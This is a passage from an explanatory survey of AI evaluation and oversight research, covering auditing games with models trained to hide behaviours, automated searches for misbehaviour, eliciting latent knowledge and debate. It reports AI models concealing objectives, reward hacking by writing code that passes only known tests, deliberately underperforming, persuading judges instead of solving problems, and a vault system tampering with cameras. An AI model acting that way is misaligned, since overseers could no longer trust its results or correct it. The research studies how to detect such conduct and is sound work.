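All of these attackers used a ring of some kind, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variants about equally easily, whereas the programs' defence against one variant did not carry over to the next. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

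The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Still, an evaluator who retrains a system on the failures from one search should then run a new search, because the system is most likely to have learned to avoid the old failures.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

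A language model's conversations have no final score, and nobody knows in advance what is wrong with an ordinary model. Researchers therefore play auditing games, in which they train a model to behave in some unwanted way and ask auditors who don't know the behaviour to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

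This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Auditors did worse in another game. Sheshadri and colleagues report that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

For their own study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. Using an AI auditor let the researchers repeat each audit many times, and they ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

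The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools used a helper model to write a wide range of prompts and collected the audited model's answers. Success rose to 58.0% when the prompts were raw text for the audited model to continue, 53.2% when it had to write the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% when it had to continue an answer that the tool had begun. The same three techniques gave almost no benefit when the auditor had to think up the prompts itself.

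Varying the prompts helped even when the auditor did not know what to look for. When models that praised Anthropic researchers wrote the user's messages, they tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The auditor found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it with chat alone.

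Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped on some models. In one case, the auditor identified a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the activity into interpretable features. But these tools never did better overall than the best ways of varying the prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. The success rate averaged 51.3% across tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where most tools made the auditor less successful than it was with chat alone.

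The auditor often had evidence of a behaviour and still missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known test cases. The tool for examining internal activity produced features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

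A ready-made list of suspicions could also mislead the auditor. The summaries came from Petri, an automated auditing program that started from 106 instructions, largely about opportunities for serious sabotage. With the summaries, the auditor recognised models that deferred to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. It questioned the models roughly a third as often as before, and in half of the runs it asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Overall success fell to 30.9%.

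All 14 behaviours have short English descriptions, so the auditor did not fail for lack of a word. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but choosing the right one from so many possibilities is hard. Their benchmark cannot show how much harder an unnamed concept would be to find, because they planted every behaviour from a description.

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours would help with natural ones.

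### Searches for behaviour that nobody planted

Other searches look for behaviour that developers neither planted nor expected. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, searched automatically for single prompts that made six openly available language models misbehave. One method used the model's internals to gradually change a prompt so that a chosen behaviour became more likely, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts. They found over 1,300 patterns of misbehaviour, ranging from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm.

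The researchers could search for a behaviour without knowing what would trigger it, and often they still don't know. They cannot explain, for instance, why one model replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. But they had to describe the behaviour itself in a list of yes-or-no questions, which a judging model applied to each response. When the questions were too loose, the search found responses that satisfied them without showing the intended behaviour. An early list for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, so people reviewed the results and corrected the questions over several rounds.

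Some of the behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses to their prompt. Even an evaluator who had the right prompt and tried it 100 times would miss such a behaviour about 37% of the time. The search also covered only responses to a single message, so it would not have found a model that changed gradually over a conversation.

Results from one attempt can guide the next. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests computer-operating AI agents by making small changes to harmless instructions, then revising them based on what the agents do. Between 68.8% and 86.2% of the successful cases required at least one revision, so the initial guesses alone would have missed most of them.

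Two other approaches do not even require a description of the unwanted behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses a vector to represent how training changed the model's behaviour on each prompt in a random sample from real users. It compares these vectors with vectors for individual training examples and groups similar vectors for people to review. The groups included changes in formatting, longer answers and a set of contaminated training examples. People still have to recognise what a group's members have in common, which could be difficult if the concept is unfamiliar.

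OpenAI looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. AI reviewers then identified some problems that users seemed unable to notice. But a user's mood doesn't help much in finding any proxy that pleases people, such as flattery.

Automated searches also report patterns that do not exist. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, one bad response, from a failure mode, a general tendency. One verified failure case is enough to fail a system on a test. But an entry on a list of proxies is a claim about a general tendency, and a few striking examples are weak evidence for that claim.

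Madras and colleagues measured the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported patterns that are not real. For common methods that use language models to find patterns, it was between 0.4 and 0.95. To lower it, they split the budget, using half to propose patterns and half to test them on new responses. Each pattern then gets an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the pattern isn't real. To keep the false discovery rate below α with up to K candidate patterns, they accept the k strongest, where k is the largest number that satisfies

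k · E_k / K ≥ 1/α,

and E_k is the kth largest e-value. With 20 candidates and a target of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 200, but five patterns can pass together with 40 each.

This brought the rate down to about the target but found 36% fewer real patterns on average with the same number of queries. Part of the loss occurs because the researchers must set K in advance, and a high K raises the standard of evidence for every pattern. Their own method, DISCO, instead uses the number of patterns it tested, and it found more real patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee.

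## Whether people can judge behaviour that turns on a concept they cannot learn

A search for failures needs a way to recognise them. In Go, the rules determine who won, and in the audits of language models, a description of the planted behaviour determined whether the auditor had found it. If a proxy depends on an alien concept (one that people cannot learn), the evaluator has no such description. The evaluator may not need one if they can see from the behaviour itself that something has gone wrong.

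### A robot that hits dummies

Imagine a delivery robot that should stop for pedestrians. In its training footage, the camera left a faint pattern of pixels around almost every person. The robot learned to stop for this pattern, which is too subtle and variable for people to learn. Evaluators test the robot in different weather and with several makes of camera, placing 200 padded dummies in its path. It stops for 170 and hits 30.

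Anyone at the track can count the collisions. Evaluators need only the concepts "pedestrian" and "hit", which they all have, to judge the robot. They don't need to recognise the pattern or even suspect that it exists. They can't say which pedestrians are at risk, but they can tell that a robot that hits 15% of them is not ready for the street. Most of the proxies described so far also lead to failures that people can recognise without knowing the proxy. Anyone can see that the CoinRun agent has run past the coin, or that a network has called a dog a cat.

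### The guarded diamond

Judging behaviour is much harder if the evaluator can't tell whether the system succeeded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates a large array of machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video it expects them to rate best.

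Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. They would give a good rating to a sequence that keeps a thief out, but also to one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. "Keep the diamond looking safe" is therefore a proxy for "keep the diamond safe". An evaluator could list this proxy in plain English, but would still record a perfect swap, which is a separating input, as a success after watching it.

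The concept people are missing concerns the method of tampering. In one case Christiano and colleagues describe, the system uses physics that people don't understand, exploiting a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent. People know what it means for the diamond to be gone, but they can't tell that it has gone.

The predictor presumably represents the theft internally, since it could predict what the camera would show after the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means extracting this kind of information from a model. The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on cases where they are sure of the answer.

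Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond there | Diamond there | Diamond there |
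| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond gone | Diamond gone | Diamond gone |
| The thief takes it behind a perfect fake video | Diamond gone | Diamond there | Diamond there |

Let t(x) be the true answer in case x and h(x) the answer a person would give. If the trainers use only cases in which h(x) = t(x), the direct translator and the human simulator both make no errors, however many cases there are. The two reporters give different answers only when h(x) and t(x) differ, but the label in those cases is h(x), so training would penalise the direct translator for answering honestly. Careless labelling is therefore worse than having too few labels, because the human simulator can copy people's mistakes and the direct translator can't.

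*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves this formally. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system could learn to predict, every system that is optimal for that feedback in all situations simulates the evaluator. If the feedback is faultless, the paper proves a weaker result, that training may still produce the simulator. This result assumes that the training procedure does not favour any one of several equally capable systems, so it does not show that the simulator is likely. It also assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the further difficulty of a concept that only the system has.

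Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training prefer the direct translator, such as penalising complicated reporters. Looking up one fact sounds simpler than copying a person's whole way of reasoning, but it may be more complicated if the predictor describes the room atom by atom and the reporter has to find the diamond in that description. They also considered checking whether a reporter's answers are consistent across cases. A reporter looks suspicious if it reports tampering when the tampering is obvious but reports none in an almost identical case where it is hidden. However, a bad reporter might learn to give consistent answers. They rejected any method for which they could imagine a failure, however improbable, so some rejected methods may still work in practice.

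### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes an evaluator who can't judge an action can judge its result later. The bank can see whether a borrower repaid the loan, and the owner of the diamond can take it from the vault to a jeweller. The developers of the Go system that chose practice positions could give its positions to half of the students and ordinary ones to the rest, then compare their results after a term, without needing to recognise the pattern in the stones.

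An experiment in mathematics gives some idea of how much it helps to have known answers to check against. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a language model learned to solve competition-style problems. When a program rewarded it for matching the known answers, its accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3%. When a weaker model judged the solutions instead, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as training continued, although the judge's rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to persuade the judge. Without the known answers, the researchers could not have seen when to stop training.

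But people must see the outcome before the harm becomes irreversible, and the system must not be able to fake it. Christiano and colleagues consider installing many sensors that monitor one another. They think this is worthwhile, but expect that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat all the sensors. They also dislike the idea of an arms race between the owner and the owner's security system. A check can also come too early. They imagine an advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Someone who checked on the viewer after 24 hours would find nothing wrong.

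Waiting for results also relies on a human concept of success. Someone must decide whether a repaid loan is a good outcome if the borrower took out a worse loan to repay it. People can't measure success if they can't say what result they want.

### Training on cases people can judge

Another reply is to train a system on cases people can judge and rely on it to apply the same standard to the rest. According to *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), this works if the cases people understand vary enough in the strengths of the relevant features.

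Applied to the vault, the condition shows what is missing. Suppose a reporter's score for "safe" is

w₁a + w₂b,

where a is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if a person would believe it is there and 0 otherwise. In every case that people understand, a = b, so their labels can reveal only the sum w₁ + w₂. The weights (1, 0), which follow the truth, fit exactly as well as (0, 1), which follow belief. Any number of further cases with a = b would leave that unchanged.

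Even where researchers know all the answers, training on easy cases does not carry over reliably. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions to estimate how hard each question was. In their formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

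1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

The researchers sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training. Earlier studies had mixed results on this, and one found that training on easy examples worked almost as well as training on hard ones.

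Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often different from the ones that are hard for models. School grade and expert ratings, for example, were only weakly related to difficulty for models. An evaluator who trains a system on cases that people find easy can't assume that those cases are easy for the system, or that the remaining cases are just harder versions of them.

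Some methods use no human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one that searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model. One of its tests was predicting whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, which models do much better than people. Prompts with weak human labels failed to bring out the model's full ability on this task. But when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected the sun with quality. The method can bring out a concept already prominent in the model, but it can't identify which concept people want.

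A method for eliciting what a model knows may pick up a prominent concept instead of the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and added a note that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The note was unrelated to correctness, but it distracted both the methods without labels and a method trained on an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. When the researchers asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Combining several methods helped only partly.

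An evaluator would worry most about the note, because "someone agrees with this" is close to what the human simulator reports. The researchers had the right answers, so they could see the errors and decide which end of a label-free scale meant "true". Without those answers, a person would have to look at the sorted cases and recognise which of the two groups was the true one.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight of each example was, then asking it, once deployed, to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. This depends on the model extrapolating from poor and good evaluators to an ideal one in the way people intend. The model could instead learn what a very careful person would believe, which would still be wrong if no one could understand the tampering.

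### Help from other models

If the evaluator can't judge the behaviour alone, another model might explain what to look for. In debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this and related methods on 507 people. Each person chose between two statements about an unfamiliar subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. By design, about half of them started with a false belief about the subject in general. In the basic version, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When one adviser argued for a single answer, right or wrong,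 accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The improvement is evidence for debate, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the participants were split evenly, each of the five versions had about 100 people, which gives the 57.6% figure a margin of error of about 10 points. Combining people's votes worked better. With votes weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individuals who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of the judgements were that confident.

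Even judges this weak could be useful in a large test if their mistakes were independent of the proxy. On 200 separating inputs, judges with 57.6% accuracy would credit a faithful system with about 115 successes on average, and a system that always followed the proxy with about 85. But in the vault, their mistakes are correlated with the proxy because the system selects actions that look good to people, so adding more judges of the same kind would make the wrong verdict look more certain.

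An earlier experiment is consistent with Carro and colleagues' result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims by 6.9 points, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3. Relying on one adviser may also become riskier as models improve. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), earlier work found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, whether or not the advisers were right, and so became less accurate.

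Experiments with AI judges show more clearly when a second opinion helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer unopposed. The critic raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

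The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In those three, the judge endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so most of the benefit came from the first critique. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

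A useful critique of a program might be an input on which it fails, because the judge can run the program on that input and see the failure without understanding how the program works. Similarly, a critic could tell the vault's owner to weigh the diamond, if the fake has a different weight. People could then judge a case that they otherwise couldn't. This works only if such a check exists and the critic has a reason to reveal it.

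Kenton and colleagues gave a critic that reason by training it alongside the system that solved the mathematics problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, which closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program that checked answers, and it stayed near that peak. But in preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic learned a proxy of its own, sounding convincing to the judge, and won almost every time by writing more. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words.

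All of these experiments used plain-English questions or problems with known answers. None tested whether help works when the deciding evidence depends on a concept that the judge can't learn. Christiano and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it would, even with honest and capable assistants. Explaining what the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did. The best model of the world might also contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer use it to answer their own question. They add that people might quickly recognise the right correspondence once they saw it, but the researchers could not say how this would work in general.

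### What a passed test shows

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 independent cases from one distribution, meaning one fixed way of producing cases, and finds no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each case, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The failure rate on that distribution is therefore below about 1% at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the whole test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the system is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it is not necessarily 95%.

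A failure rate just under 1% could still be far too high, because a system that handles a million requests a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. The cases must also be independent. If the evaluator made 30 small variations on each of ten situations, and the system always passed or failed all 30 together, the test would amount to ten cases, and the limit would be about 26%.

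The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If the evaluator notices only a share d of them, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes about 0.0099/d. That is about 2% for an evaluator who notices half of the failures and about 10% for one who notices a tenth. For a system that always fools the camera, d is zero, so 300 successes give no limit.

However many cases a system passes, they don't show how it will behave on a different distribution. The CoinRun agent could have passed 300 levels with the coin at the far right and still run past the coin when it was placed elsewhere. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and even a small change in the prompt can affect their behaviour, as it did when Nief and colleagues left out the opening instruction in their test for a love of wolves.
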